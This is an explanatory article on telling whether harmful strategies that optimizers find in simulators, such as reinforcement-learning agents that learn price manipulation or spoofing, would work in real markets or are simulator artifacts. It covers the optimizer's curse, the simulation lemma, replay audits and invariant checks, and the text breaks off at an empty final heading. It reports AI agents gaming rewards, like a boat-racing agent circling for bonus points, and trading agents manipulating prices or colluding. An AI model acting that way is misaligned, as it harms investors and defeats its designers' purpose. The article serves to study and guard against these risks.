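# How to Tell Whether a Harmful Strategy Found in Simulation Would Work in the Real World

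## What makes an exploit real and what makes it a simulator artifact

Engineers and economists build simulators to try out actions that would be expensive or dangerous in the real world. A simulator is a program that imitates a system, such as a market or a robot's workbench, by computing what would happen after each action. An optimizer is a procedure that searches the simulator for the highest-scoring strategy. It may use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, or evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates and varies them. Sometimes the winning strategy is an exploit, meaning that it scores well by harming others or breaking the system. Whoever finds one has to work out whether it would also work outside the simulator.

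This has become a practical problem in finance. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent that learned to profit from its own effect on a simulated price without being told how the price responded to trades. Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, used an evolutionary search that found a repeating cycle of buying, pushing the price up and selling. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on AI speculators that could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices have risen. Such work relies on simulation because theory offers little help. Goldstein (2026) explains that economists have no established notion of equilibrium for large reinforcement-learning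 algorithms that interact with one another.

The Bank of England is also running simulations to test the risks AI poses to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude and amplify volatility.

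Suppose an economist at a regulator trains an agent in a simulated market, and the agent makes money by driving the price up and selling. Tsaknaki and colleagues caution that agents may learn such behaviour even when it is "undesirable or unrealistic", and the right response depends on which it is. If a real trader could make the same profit, the regulator may need new surveillance or new rules; otherwise, the economist needs a better simulator. Nobody can find out by trying the strategy in a real market, because the losses would fall on real investors and many countries prohibit the practice.

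### The market terms

Exchanges usually match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody meets that price. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against the best offers in the book.

Suppose the book holds offers to sell 100 shares at €10.00 and another 100 at €10.05. A market order for 150 shares buys all 100 at €10.00 and 50 at €10.05, which raises the cheapest remaining offer by five cents. The price change that a trade causes is called price impact. Impact is transient if it fades as new sellers arrive, and permanent if it stays.

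A round trip is a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no holdings. Most profitable round trips make money because the trader forecast the price well or was lucky. In dynamic arbitrage, the profit comes only from the trader's own impact on the price. Following the economists Huberman and Stanzl, Tsaknaki and colleagues say that dynamic arbitrage exists when some series of trades v₁, …, v_T (purchases positive, sales negative) adds up to zero and has a positive expected cash flow. Such a profit is hard to make because buying raises the price the trader pays and selling lowers the price the trader gets. Either the price must respond unevenly to different ways of trading the same number of shares, or other traders must join in.

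Many papers call dynamic arbitrage "price manipulation", which can be confused with the legal term "market manipulation". In the legal and everyday sense, market manipulation is trading meant to mislead others or distort a price. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes it as artificially raising or lowering market prices for gain. One well-known form is spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel so that others see demand or supply that does not exist.

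### Real, artificial and conditional

An exploit found in simulation reveals a real vulnerability if it would use the same weakness in the real system. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes a case from April 2025. An account on X with just over 1,100 followers posted falsely that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the rumour. No optimizer was involved, but one that had learned to profit by planting a false headline in a simulated market would have found a weakness that the real market also has.

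A simulator artifact is an exploit that works only because the simulator departs from the real system. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of simulated robot tests, describes a robot that places a can in a basket and lets go. Within one simulation step of four milliseconds, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, with no part of the robot touching it. The physics engine had wrongly computed that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, and it forced the two apart. The robot was carrying out its ordinary task, but if a safety engineer set an optimizer to look for ways the arm could injure a bystander, it might well return this throw, which would not happen with a real can.

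A conditional vulnerability works in reality only when stated conditions hold. In the case of spoofing, AFM points out that a self-learning algorithm with shares to sell may discover that placing fake buy orders gets it a better price if those orders prompt others to buy. The exploit therefore works only if other traders watch the order book for signs of demand. A verdict that an exploit is conditional is incomplete until someone has found out how often the condition holds in the relevant market.

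The difference between how a simulator and the real system respond to the same actions is the reality gap. Every simulator has one, so its mere existence decides nothing about a given exploit. What counts is whether the exploit's gain depends on it. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, express the effect of the gap on a strategy π as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

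where ψ is one measure of performance, applied in the same way in the simulator and in reality. The formula is useful, but a large G does not by itself mark an artifact. Take a strategy that earns 100 in the simulator and loses 5 in reality, and another that earns 1,000 in the simulator and 300 in reality. The gap is 105 for the loser and 700 for the earner, yet it is the earner that a regulator should worry about. The number that matters is ψ_real, and in a market nobody may lawfully measure it by running the exploit. All the evidence has to be indirect.

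### Where a simulator can be wrong

In robotics, Da and colleagues sort the sources of the reality gap into what an agent observes, what it can do, how the world changes and what reward it receives. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses a similar division and gives a symptom and a diagnostic test for each kind of error. Markets and roads also need a category for other actors, because much of what happens there depends on other people. That gives four places to look: how the world responds, how the other actors behave, which starting situations occur, and what counts as success.

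An error in how the simulated world responds shows up when the same commands produce different results in the simulator and on the real system. *Physical AI* gives the example of robots that open office drawers. At one site, the real robots stall in mid-pull. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot makes the same approach but opens the drawer easily. Since the simulation reproduces the approach but not the stall, the fault is probably in the simulated drawer. Measurements with a force-sensing gripper then show that the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated one lacks. Leaving out delays and sensor faults is the same kind of error, and many simulators do so by carrying out actions instantly and giving the agent perfect information. In a simulated market, the equivalent error would be in the rule that turns trades into price changes.

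Other actors are harder to simulate accurately. One warning sign is a victim who keeps losing in the same way without changing their behavior. Real traders who keep losing money tend to adapt or leave, and a real driver brakes when a car cuts in. If an exploit depends on simulated people who don't react in these ways, its success may reflect the rule that controls them more than how any real market or road works. This sign isn't conclusive, though, because some real people are also slow to learn.

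Sometimes a simulation runs correctly but starts in an unrealistic state. The exploit then works from only a few starting situations, which an analyst can see by breaking the results down by starting situation. The exploit is an artifact if the real system never gets into those situations, and a conditional vulnerability if it rarely does. Zhou and colleagues found simulated objects that began an episode already sunk into the surface beneath them, which no real object does. They also found that a physics error had affected which starting situations one benchmark used to test robots. The benchmark keeps only situations in which its scripted demonstration succeeds. For the can-and-basket task, it had excluded 22 situations because the demonstration failed, and in 16 of them the demonstration had run into a false ejection.

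Finally, the simulator may credit a success that would not be one in reality. *Physical AI* describes a part that passes the check because it reaches the right depth in a hole, but would not hold in a real fixture. In a market, the equivalent is a paper profit. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at an average of €10.20, and its last purchase lifts the price to €10.50. A program that values the shares at the last price reports a gain of €300. But if selling them would push the average sale price down to €10.10, the agent has lost €100. A profit that disappears when the agent has to sell everything before the end is a sign of this artifact. Tsaknaki and colleagues rule it out by requiring their agent to finish with no shares.

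A strategy can look like cheating without being a simulator artifact, so its appearance is not evidence of whether it would work in the real world. AFM describes an agent in a boat-racing game that ignored the finish line and went round in circles collecting bonus points. This is usually called specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. The agent used rules that the game really had, and a spoofing algorithm may likewise use habits that real traders have.

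### False alarms and dismissals

A judge can raise a false alarm by mistaking an artifact for a real vulnerability, or wrongly dismiss a real vulnerability as an artifact.

False alarms waste effort and may do harm. In the example of the ejected can, the simulator's error was counted as the robot's failure. One control program, LingBot-VA, failed that task 23 times in 90 episodes, and 21 of the failures contained a false ejection. An engineer who took them at face value would have retrained a program that had often placed the can correctly. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the fault in the physics engine, the program succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. The stakes are larger in finance. AFM expects self-learning algorithms to lower trading costs for pension funds and other investors, so a regulator who restricts them because of an artifact gives up that benefit,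 and fewer people will heed the next warning.

Dismissing a real exploit as an artifact leaves the weakness open, and the people on the other side of the trade lose money. It is not clear that anyone would compensate them. AFM holds that firms stay fully accountable for what their algorithms do, but Mizuta cites a legal argument that in the United States a builder who never intended manipulation may escape responsibility for it. Dismissal is also tempting because every simulator has known faults to point to. The can example shows that a simulator error can be present in an episode without determining its outcome. When the auditors replayed the failed episodes with a limit on how fast the engine may push bodies apart, 18 of them became successes, so at least three of the 21 failures with an ejection remained failures.

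Whether it is worse to dismiss a real exploit or to act on a false one depends on the case. Let p be the probability that the exploit is real, D the loss from dismissing it if it is, and F the loss from acting if it is not. Acting has the lower expected loss when pD > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F/(F + D). If a wrongful dismissal does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once p passes 10%. The threshold is also lower when the response costs less. For example, AFM suggests that firms keep records of each retraining and each change of objective, which costs far less than a ban.

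### Exploits that a simulator hides

An exploit that would work in reality may also never appear in the simulator. The standard way to test a trading program is the backtest, which runs it against recorded prices and adds up what it would have earned. In a backtest, the price at 10:05 is whatever it was on the day, no matter how many shares the program bought at 10:04. The program cannot drive the price up, so a search cannot learn that doing so is profitable. Mizuta ran the same evolutionary search with simulated prices that responded to its trades and with prices that did not. The search found manipulation only when its trades moved the price.

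A search can also miss an exploit that exists in its simulator. In the simulated market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, neither the learning agent nor an alternative method that estimated the price rule from data could find the manipulation when volatility was high. The expected profit was unchanged, since their formula for it does not include volatility, but random price movements obscured the signal. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody has checked that the simulator lets trades move prices and that the search can find a known exploit.

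When a search finds an exploit, it makes sense to start with the checks that need only the simulator. The first is to replay the exploit while changing one part at a time. The next is to examine how realistic the simulated market is, including whether its price-impact rule creates profit from nothing and whether its victims and rivals behave like real ones. The exploit can then be tried in other simulators and, where safe and lawful, on the real system. Nobody may run that last trial on a real market, so records of past trading have to take its place.

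## Why a search for harmful strategies often finds simulator errors first

A search for harmful strategies may score thousands of candidates and report only the highest-scoring one. That strategy can rank first because it is effective or because the simulator scores it too high, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A larger search creates more chances for an overrated strategy to rank first.

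### The best of many scores is usually too high

Suppose a search covers 1,000 strategies that each have a real-world value of 0. The simulator scores each one with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A typical strategy scores near 0, but the highest score is about 3.2. If the search also includes one strategy with a real-world value of 2, that strategy ranks first only about one time in eight, and a worthless strategy ranks first the rest of the time.

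Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. To see why, let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. The disappointment is A's estimate minus A's true value. B's true value is at least as high as A's, so the disappointment is at least A's estimate minus B's true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, so this difference is at least B's estimate minus B's true value, which averages zero.

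The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. It is 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and 1.54 with ten. Clear differences between the options reduce it. If three options have true values of −2, 0 and 2, the best one wins 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is only 0.21, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The strategy worth 2 has the same lead over its nearest rival in the example with a thousand rivals, but it usually loses there because it has so many.

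Errors that affect all strategies equally matter less. If a simulated market adds the same amount to every strategy's profit, their ranking stays the same. Errors that favor particular strategies, such as a price rule that is wrong only for very large orders, can change which strategy wins. Rerunning the winner with new random numbers will not expose such an error, because every run uses the same wrong rule.

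One response is to vary the simulator. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) trained a robot's control program on many versions of a simulator at once, each with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and similar parameters. They proved that the winning program's average score is still too high in expectation, even if the errors in the parameters average zero. More draws reduce this bias. But the result assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the draws, so it does not cover a mechanism that every version of the simulator leaves out.

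Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each score with a prior estimate. In the example, the odds that a given strategy is the real one start at about 1 to 1,000. A strategy worth 2 is about 81 times as likely as a worthless one to score 3.2, so a strategy with that score has a 7.5% chance of being real. A score of 5 raises the chance to about 75%. This calculation relies on errors being normally distributed, but simulators sometimes make far larger errors than that distribution predicts, as the can that shot out of its basket shows. If such faults are possible, a very high score may be a sign of one.

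### How small errors add up

A harmful strategy usually takes many steps, and an error at one step can affect all the later ones. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how much the simulated and real scores can differ. It assumes a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible score is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

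Let ε be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states, in any situation and after any action. If the simulator has the rewards right, the reality gap of a strategy π satisfies

|ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

When γ = 0.99, roughly 100 steps count toward the score. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because an error can happen at any of these steps, and each error can distort all later rewards. With an error of 1% per step, the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing because no score can exceed 100.

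Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof counts too much error. It lets the simulator go wrong again at every step, even when the simulated and real runs have already parted. By tracking how much the two still overlap, they derived the smallest bound that always holds:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

In a worst-case example set in a market, a scheme earns 1 at every step, but each step carries a 1% chance that the exchange closes the trader's account for good. If future earnings are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, a simulator that leaves out the closures gives the scheme a score of 100, while its real value is about 50.3. The simulator therefore overstates the scheme's value by about 49.7.

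A worst-case bound limits how large the error can be, but most strategies may have errors far below it. The bound also doesn't show whether the simulator overrates or underrates a particular strategy. It can sometimes prove that an exploit works. For example, if a scheme scores 60 in the simulator and the error cannot exceed 49.7, the scheme must earn at least 10.3 in reality. But the bound cannot prove that a scheme earns nothing, because even a very large error is compatible with some real profit.

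But ε has to hold everywhere, and nobody knows its value for a real market. Average accuracy can't replace it, because a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which an optimizer can learn to visit repeatedly, as Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*.

A search depends more on the order of the strategies than on their exact scores. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a simulator as exploitable if it ranks one strategy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that, if strategies may change their rules over time, any simulator that gives them different scores must either rank them all correctly or reverse at least one pair. A market simulator is unlikely to get the whole ranking right, so it probably reverses at least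 one pair. However, the proof shows only that such a pair exists. The difference between the two strategies may be tiny, and a search may never find them.

### Leaving the situations that anyone has checked

Developers usually check a simulator against recordings of strategies that somebody has already used. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma, which splits the error in a strategy's score into two parts. One is the simulator's error on the recorded data, and the other grows with the difference between the new strategy and the one that produced the recordings. A search keeps changing the strategy as long as the score rises, so it can make the second part large while the first stays small. For example, a market simulator fitted to ordinary trading days may have little data on what happens when an agent tries to buy a tenth of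 the day's volume in one minute.

Researchers who train robots in learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict what happens next, run into the same problem. *WoVR* (2026) describes long simulated runs in which early errors build up until the robot appears to succeed at a task it would have failed in reality, and training then rewards the false success. Another system, World-VLA-Loop, feeds runs of each updated strategy back into its simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed strategy leads to.

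Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the effect on a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. They ran ten evolutionary searches for the best gait in simulation and tried each winner on the robot. The winning gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in simulation, but only 411 on the real robot. The researchers then ran 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot to map how well different gaits worked. In a large region of the map, gaits scored highly in the simulator but barely moved the real robot, partly because the simulator handled slipping feet badly.

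### A simulated robot that almost never fell

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) shows that a simulator can be accurate on recordings and still mislead a search. Singh rebuilt a published simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained copies of it on recorded walking. The copies were accurate on recordings that Singh had held back from training. Singh then used three of the copies to train walking policies and ran each policy 80 times in a separate physics simulation.

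The three policies fell in all 80 physics episodes, although at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators had ended in a fall. They had also scored higher in their own simulators (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than a policy trained in the original developers' simulator, which had scored 2.07 but fell in only 10% of its physics episodes.

Singh traced the failure to the recording, which contained 10,000 time steps and no falls. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded training data than those of the developers' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the developers' simulator.

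A market simulator could have the same flaw. Records of ordinary trading rarely show what happens after someone starts manipulating a price, such as the exchange freezing the account or other traders withdrawing their offers. A simulator trained on those records may almost never produce these responses, which would make manipulation look safer than it is. An analyst can check for this problem by measuring how much the exploit's order sizes and market conditions differ from those in the records.

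Better predictions did not solve the problem. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' simulator and trained each a little further on data from the physics simulation. All 18 made more accurate predictions one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. A more useful check was to take a policy already known to walk and see how well it did in each simulator. For a market simulator, that would mean running familiar trading strategies and comparing the results with what they earn in practice.

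The audit also shows that errors do not always grow as they do in the simulation lemma's worst case. Copies trained to predict only one or two steps ahead amplified small errors, but copies trained on eight or more of their own predicted steps damped them.

Singh's evidence comes from one robot with one gait, and the final test was run in a physics model that Singh built by hand, not on a real robot. Passing the test was at least possible, since the developers' own policy fell in only one of 80 episodes.

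### Training a simulator against the policies that would exploit it

Dann and colleagues propose to build simulators with the optimizer in mind. They describe training as a game between two players. One player looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. The other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. In symbols, the aim is

min over simulators M̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

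where M is the real system and V_π is the value of policy π.

Searching through every policy would take too long, so the practical method looks for errors one step at a time. A second neural network, the critic, learns to tell real next states from simulated ones. The method then trains an agent whose reward is the simulator's error, so the agent goes where the simulator is most wrong. The data it collects there are used in the next round of training. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest possible gap between simulated and real value is at most a constant times the best score such an agent could achieve. If that score is low, no policy can gain much from the simulator's errors.

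They also prove that, if the simulator learns well enough over many rounds, the average gap on the policies it has faced falls to a floor that depends on how good the best simulator of the chosen design could be. More rounds will not add traders who learn if the design cannot represent them.

In tests on five simulated control tasks, the method cut prediction error in the sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. On one task, a pendulum, the average error rose because the method reduced accuracy in other regions. In a separate test on four tasks, policies trained only in the resulting simulators came close to the best achievable performance, while ordinary training failed on three of the four. Both sets of tests used simulations in place of real systems.

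Markets pose a further problem because the method needs samples from the real system in the situations where the simulator is weak. Dann and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the data cover the states an adversary will visit. For a manipulative strategy, collecting those data could mean manipulating a real market. Developers can still attack a market simulator without trading. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) attacked a neural network that simulates an order book and used the weaknesses they found to make it more realistic and robust.

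### Why the exploit may still be real

These are good reasons to doubt an exploit found by a large search, but a particular exploit may not depend on any of the simulator's errors. The simulator used by Mouret and colleagues was inaccurate for some gaits, but they found many that covered more than 900 millimetres both in the simulator and on the robot.

Some optimizers also stay within what their simulator can predict. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual scores for a policy that swings up a two-part pendulum. The paper suggests this is because the method plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Similarly, errors have less room to build up in an exploit that takes three trades than in one that takes three thousand.

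A result may be worth acting on even if it is probably not real. In the example with 1,000 worthless strategies, the top result is real about one time in eight. That is enough to justify acting if wrongly dismissing a real result does nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

A simulator can also inflate the score of a strategy that works in the real world. The winning gaits that Mouret and colleagues found covered about a third as much distance on the real robot as in simulation, although the results varied widely between searches.

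## Replay the exploit and change one part of the simulator at a time

An analyst can find out which part of the simulator produced an exploit by running the exploit again, since its score does not show this. The analyst replays the recorded run with nothing changed, then reruns it with one component changed, such as the friction between two surfaces or the rule that sets prices. If the replay matches the recording exactly, any difference in the rerun must come from the change.

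Zhou and colleagues give a detailed example in their robot audit, which examined the can that shot out of its basket. Their tool, SimuGuard, works with five sets of simulated robot tests. The errors it found mostly made the robot's control program perform worse in the tests, whereas an exploit benefits from an error. Tracing the error works the same way in both cases, because it depends only on how the result changes when a component changes.

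### Record the run and reproduce it exactly

A video or a list of results is too coarse a record because the false ejection takes a single simulation step, which falls between two frames of the video. At each step, SimuGuard therefore records the commands to the robot's joints, the position and speed of every object, and every contact between objects. The recording must not alter the run. The auditors compared 59 object trajectories with the recorder on and off, and each was the same in both cases.

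To replay an episode, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random draws, and applies the recorded commands from the first step. In a test on 96 failed episodes totalling 2.42 million steps, the replays matched the recordings bit for bit. Starting from a saved state halfway through would be quicker but less accurate, because PhysX, the physics engine in the can task, cannot restore its state exactly once objects touch. Runs started this way drifted by millimetres to centimetres.

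An exact match can depend on inputs that are easy to overlook. The benchmark's success check uses the commanded gripper opening, which is not part of the physics. When the auditors left this value out, only 7 of 12 replays of a bowl-stacking task ended with the recorded result. In another benchmark, an unseeded random generator placed the fixtures, so setting the benchmark's seed did not fully determine the scene.

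For a market simulator, the record should include every order, cancellation and trade, the sequence in which the exchange handled simultaneous messages, and the random draws used in each trader's decisions. If replaying the exploit's orders earns a different profit, the record is missing something that affects the profit.

A replay also has to use the recorded actions. The control program LingBot-VA chooses its actions partly at random. In 21 failed episodes, the auditors let it take control starting one second before the first false ejection, and 10 of those episodes succeeded with the physics unchanged. If the auditors had also changed a setting, they might have credited it with all 10 successes.

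### Shorten the strategy

An exploit found by search often contains steps that do nothing. The analyst can delete half of the actions, rerun the rest, and keep the deletion if the exploit still works. Repeating this with smaller and smaller pieces leaves a version in which every step matters. Programmers use the same technique to shrink inputs that crash a program.

Suppose an agent sends 3,000 orders in a simulated day and still profits when only 12 remain: nine small purchases, two large buy orders that it cancels, and one large sale. If the profit disappears without the cancelled orders, the exploit resembles spoofing, and the analyst should look at how the simulated traders interpret the order book. If the nine purchases and the sale are enough, the profit more likely comes from the price rule. Removing orders can also turn one exploit into another, so it is worth checking that the short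 version profits at the same point in the run as the original.

### Test for events that should be impossible

An invariant is a condition that should hold in every run, whatever the strategy does. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short program that checks a simulated drone network for violations. It tests whether battery charge stays between 0 and 1, whether the bandwidth given to users adds up to the total, and whether the log contains the action the simulator executed. The last test is needed because a safety filter may change a command before the simulator executes it, and a log of the original commands would then describe actions that never happened. Bista recommends running such checks before tuning the learning algorithm.

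In a simulated market, conservation means that every share someone buys is a share someone else sells, and that cash enters or leaves only through named accounts, such as those for dividends. Accounting checks can confirm that no order trades at a price worse than its limit, and that an agent's profit equals the change in its cash once it has no holdings left. Timing checks can confirm that no order trades before it reaches the exchange, and that no agent acts on a future price. Bista lists leaked future data as a cause of unrealistically high performance.

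These checks need a small tolerance, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. On a standard computer, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, as Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) point out in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*. An optimizer could still exploit a tiny rounding error a million times, so the analyst should also add up the deviations over the whole run.

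SimuGuard's detector is an invariant test for motion. It looks for objects that start moving faster than the robot or gravity can explain, in three stages:

- **Sudden motion at a contact.** The object touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. It must then travel at least 4 centimetres and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
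- **Gravity.** The tool works out how fast the object would be moving if it had simply fallen, √(2gΔz) for a drop of height Δz, and keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. A fall of 20 centimetres gives about 2 metres per second, so the object would have to exceed 3.
- **Objects that carry other objects.** If the robot pushes a basket, the bread inside moves too. The tool drops the event if the object moved less than 1.5 times as fast as whatever was carrying it.

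The detector caught the can's false ejection, which gave the can 2.4 joules of energy. On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flagged events that people checked were real errors, so a person has to check the flags.

On the five tasks that accounted for most of the problems, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact. Nineteen of its successes also contained one, and some of those counted as successes because the can flew up and landed back in the basket. A broken invariant is therefore only a reason to investigate a run.

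### Change one component

The timing of a change affects what a rerun can show. Zhou and colleagues reran failures on the can task and, from the first step onward, limited how fast PhysX may push overlapping objects apart. Many of the failures became successes, but so did the two that contained no artifact. Making the can ten times heavier also turned those two into successes. A change that applies from the start also affects ordinary contacts, such as the robot's grip on the can, and this can alter the whole episode.

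The auditors got clearer results by keeping each run identical until 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. Of the 21 can-task failures that contained an artifact, 18 became successes with the speed limit, 14 with the heavier can and 12 with extra rounds of calculation per step. But only the speed limit stopped the can from being thrown. The can's typical top speed was 1.4 metres per second with the speed limit, 3.7 with the heavier can and 11.2 with the extra calculation. An analyst should therefore measure the suspicious event itself as well as the final score, because a change can improve the score without fixing the fault.

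This test also needs a control. The auditors applied a brief version of the same speed limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no result changed. For a market exploit, ordinary trading strategies can serve as the control. If a new fee cuts every strategy's profit by 30%, including the exploit's, we learn little about the exploit.

The reruns showed that the violent separation determined the outcome of many episodes, but not why PhysX had found an overlap to correct. In the recordings, PhysX typically reported an overlap of 21.5 millimetres, although the can had moved less than one millimetre in that step. In the episodes that the auditors examined closely, the pieces of can and basket were typically 15 millimetres apart. The auditors then ran PhysX's collision code outside the simulator on the recorded positions and got the same false contacts.

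The cause was a fixed threshold. To find the distance between two shapes, PhysX works with triangles, and it treats a triangle with corners a, b and c as too thin to use if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area. For a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres it is about 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, just below the threshold of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The small pieces of a thin basket wall produce such triangles. PhysX then stops its search too early and can report a deep overlap between objects that do not touch. A later version of PhysX uses 2⁻⁴⁶. With that value, all 20 false contacts that the auditors had traced disappeared, and four real ones kept their depth.

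The auditors could not test the repair by replaying old episodes, because the threshold also affects how the robot grips things. They ran new episodes instead, and successes rose from 89 to 98 out of 100. No episode in the repaired engine contained an artifact. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's successes barely changed, from 721 to 719 out of 780, so the repair had not made everything easier.

Rerunning the search matters for an exploit too. If the recorded orders stop making money in a repaired market simulator, the only problem may be that their timing no longer fits. A new search shows whether a similar exploit is still available.

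### Rescore the affected runs

After identifying which runs contain an error, the analyst must decide how to count them. LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes on the five tasks, and 197 of those successes contained no artifact. Across all 260 episodes, 59 contained an artifact. Without artifacts, the success rate would have been between 75.8% (197/260), if all 59 had failed, and 98.5% (256/260), if all 59 had succeeded. These limits assume that the detector missed nothing important.

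Zhou and colleagues compare four ways to choose a single number.

| Score | Treatment of the affected episodes | Assumption | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keep the recorded results | Every ejection is the control program's fault | 83.1% |
| Replay | Repeat the recorded actions with a brief speed limit on the ejected object | The program would have chosen the same actions without the ejection | 87.3% |
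| Exclusion | Drop these episodes | They were as hard as the others | 98.0% |
| Closed loop | Run new episodes with the speed limit always on | The limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% |

The choice of score can change a ranking. A second control program, HyVLA, scores higher than LingBot-VA in the reported results (90.0% to 83.1%) but lower under exclusion (95.6% to 98.0%). The closed-loop score is also flawed, because a permanent speed limit can make a task harder. On one basket task, the limit cut LingBot-VA's success rate from 90% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues use the replay score as their best estimate and report the full interval alongside it.

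The lower limit on how often an exploit works is often the most useful number. Suppose a manipulation makes money in 80 of 100 simulated markets, and 70 of those profitable runs break an accounting rule. Even if all 70 profits are false, the other ten still need an explanation.

### Compare paired runs in a simulated market

In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues applied the same idea to a market. They ran each simulated market twice from the same seed. In one run, an agent bought every share on offer within 1% of the best price. In the other, the agent was present but placed no order. The difference between the two price paths is the effect of the order. This comparison is impossible in a real market, where nobody can observe what the price would have done without the order.

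Across 100 such pairs, the price settled at a new level after the large order. When the researchers placed large orders in a replay of historical trading, the price moved back toward its old path, because recorded orders cannot respond to a new one. They suggest three reasons why the effect lasted in the interactive market: the large order removed offers from the order book, it changed the other traders' holdings, and those traders sometimes accept the current price instead of waiting for a better one. Rerunning the simulation with one factor changed at a time could separate these explanations. For example, one rerun could return all traders' holdings to their earlier levels just after the order.

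Using the same random seed is often not enough to make two runs comparable. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using simulated epidemics. Most such simulations draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If a change makes one simulated person use an extra number, everyone after that person gets a different number than in the original run. The two runs then differ by chance as well as by the change, so a harmless vaccine can appear to increase disease.

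Their solution gives each kind of decision its own sequence, resets it to a known point at every time step, and assigns each individual a fixed place in it. In a market, trader 17's decision at 10:05 would then use the same random number in both runs. The benefit follows from the variance of the difference between two results X and Y:

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y).

Suppose an exploit's profit has a standard deviation of €10 under both the old and new price rules. If the runs are independent, the variance of the difference in profit is 200. If the paired profits have a correlation of 0.99, the variance is 2, and the analyst needs a hundredth as many pairs for the same precision. Klein and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many simulations in some of their applications.

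A particularly informative rerun switches off the other traders' reactions. *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023) compares markets in which the simulated background trader reacts to the other agents' orders with markets in which it does not. If an exploit stops being profitable without these reactions, it depends on how others behave. If it still makes money on average, and the agent is not just good at forecasting prices, the analyst should look at the pricing and accounting rules. Similarly, researchers test for collusion by forcing one pricing algorithm to deviate and watching how its rivals respond.

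### Keep a profit ledger

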